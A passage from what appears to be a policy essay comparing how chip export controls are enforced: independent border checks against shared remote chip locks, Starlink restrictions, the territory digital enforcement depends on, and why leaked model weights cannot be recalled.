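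Breaches are easiest to detect when a device needs the enforcer's service to work. A Starlink terminal must report to SpaceX's network, so a Russian user who gets past registration still exposes the terminal's location. A chip with a broken lock, however, can run without reporting to the enforcer. At a physical boundary, guards may see a breach clearly and still be unable to stop it, as at Erbil, where the army that took the city was far too large to hide.

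### Independent and common failures

Two controls can lose the same number of chips on average and still carry very different risks. Suppose that smugglers send 100 shipments of 1,000 chips each, and border guards have an independent 90% chance of stopping each one:

100 shipments × 0.10 × 1,000 chips = 10,000 chips

On average, 10,000 chips get through, and there is a 94% chance that the actual number falls between 5,000 and 15,000. The chance that the guards stop every shipment is about 1 in 38,000.

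Now suppose that there is no border check, but all 100,000 chips have the same remote lock. There is a 10% chance that the lock has a flaw that lets smugglers use every chip:

0.10 × 100,000 chips = 10,000 chips

The expected loss is still 10,000 chips, but smugglers now get either nothing usable (a 90% chance) or all 100,000 chips (a 10% chance).

Whether the lock or the border is better depends on how many chips it takes to do serious harm. If the enforcer wants to slow down a rival and each extra chip does about the same damage, the two controls are equally good on average. But 1,000 H100s running for a month could break a treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The border is almost certain to let in at least that many chips, while the lock has a 10% chance of failing, so the lock is far better for enforcing that treaty. If serious harm took 50,000 chips in one place, the border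 would be safer, because the chance of 50 shipments getting through is close to zero.

Using several kinds of lock on AI chips reduces the risk that smugglers unlock all of them. If ten different designs each protect 10,000 chips, and each has an independent 10% chance of a flaw, smugglers are extremely unlikely to unlock all 100,000. But the chance that at least one design is flawed is 65%, compared with 10% for a single design. If 1,000 unlocked chips are enough to break a treaty, ten designs are therefore much worse than one.

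Redundancy inside the chip doesn't remove the risk of a shared design flaw either. Ansari notes that Petrie's thousands of security blocks avoid the single point of failure that one sealed processor creates. But the blocks all use the same design, so a mistake in it would affect every block.

This example simplifies both borders and locks. Border failures can be linked, since one corrupt customs chief can let through every shipment at a port. A flaw in the lock won't necessarily release all the chips at once if smugglers have to unlock each chip by hand.

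Enforcement failures also differ in how easily they can be fixed. A government can replace a corrupt customs chief, and SpaceX can correct a setting across its whole network. A chipmaker can repair a flawed lock, but only new chips would be sure to have the repair, since smugglers would not install the update on chips they already hold.

### The territory behind a digital control

Digital enforcement still depends on territory, even if it is outside the area where the limits apply. Nobody from SpaceX had to enter occupied Ukraine, but the company needed factories, launch sites, satellites and ground stations, all under the control of governments that allowed it to operate. The whitelist also needed Ukrainian offices to check who owned each terminal.

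A chip lock would also depend on people and facilities. The factory has to build the lock into the chip, and most advanced chips are made in Taiwan. Someone also has to guard the signing keys and run the servers that issue licences. If the enforcer lost access to the factories in a war, it could not put locks in new chips, though existing locks would keep working as long as the keys were safe.

Digital enforcement requires control of different territory from a blockade, and usually less of it. This is an advantage against a government that controls only its own country, but a much smaller one against a government that can threaten Taiwan or buy its chips elsewhere.

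Every group that lost its service or supply in these cases looked for a replacement, and some found one faster than others. The scam compounds replaced Thailand's internet cables with dishes they could buy on the black market. Russian soldiers could use radios at once, but these were so much worse that Russia lost ground. A Ukrainian analyst guessed in March that Russia would need about three months to introduce a technical solution widely. In June Russian forces were still struggling to adapt their drone tactics, according to 24 Канал's *Потеря Starlink для россиян играет на руку Украине* (2026).

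Ukraine has few alternatives to Starlink, and the European Union's satellite network is not due until 2029. Musk said that without Starlink "the Ukrainian front line would collapse immediately". He has an interest in stressing his company's importance, but the October limit had already shown how much damage a partial restriction could do.

The same dependence gives the United States its power over data centres that want Nvidia's chips, and a good substitute would reduce that power. Heim and colleagues warn of a similar problem with cloud rules, which need wide international adoption to keep AI work from moving to countries with looser rules. Customs officers have an advantage here because they can stop a Huawei chip as easily as an Nvidia one. But neither they nor Nvidia can do anything about chips that a country makes itself.

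### Why a copied model cannot be recalled

A chip is an object in one place, so guards can seize it and a digital lock can make it useless. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file of numbers known as weights. Anyone who copies the file has the same model as the original owner, and deleting one copy doesn't affect the others.

A large model with a trillion weights takes up about one terabyte if each weight needs one byte. That fits on a drive small enough for a pocket. Over an ordinary fast connection of one gigabit a second, copying it takes little more than two hours:

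8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds

A model is hard to recall once its weights have been copied. In February 2023, Meta made the weights of its LLaMA models available to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not remove them from private computers.

Encryption can help protect model weights before they leak. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them, and a thief who copied the encrypted file could not use it. But if the thief gets the unencrypted weights, they will run on any suitable hardware.

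An enforcer can still limit how much a thief can use the copy. Running a one-terabyte model takes at least two eight-chip H100 servers, since each server has only 640 gigabytes of chip memory. At the price in the Earthmade order, two servers would cost about $560,000. With 10,000 H100s, a thief could run 625 copies at once. Chip controls therefore make it much harder to use a stolen model on a large scale, but one copy may be enough for a criminal group that wants help with a few cyberattacks.

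Someone who steals a model can also change it. Ansari lists fine-tuning and distillation among the ways around compute thresholds. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, which takes a small fraction of the original computation. Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and the smaller model runs on fewer chips. To keep a forbidden model from spreading, an enforcer therefore has to stop the training run before it finishes, or at the latest intervene before anyone copies the weights out of the building.
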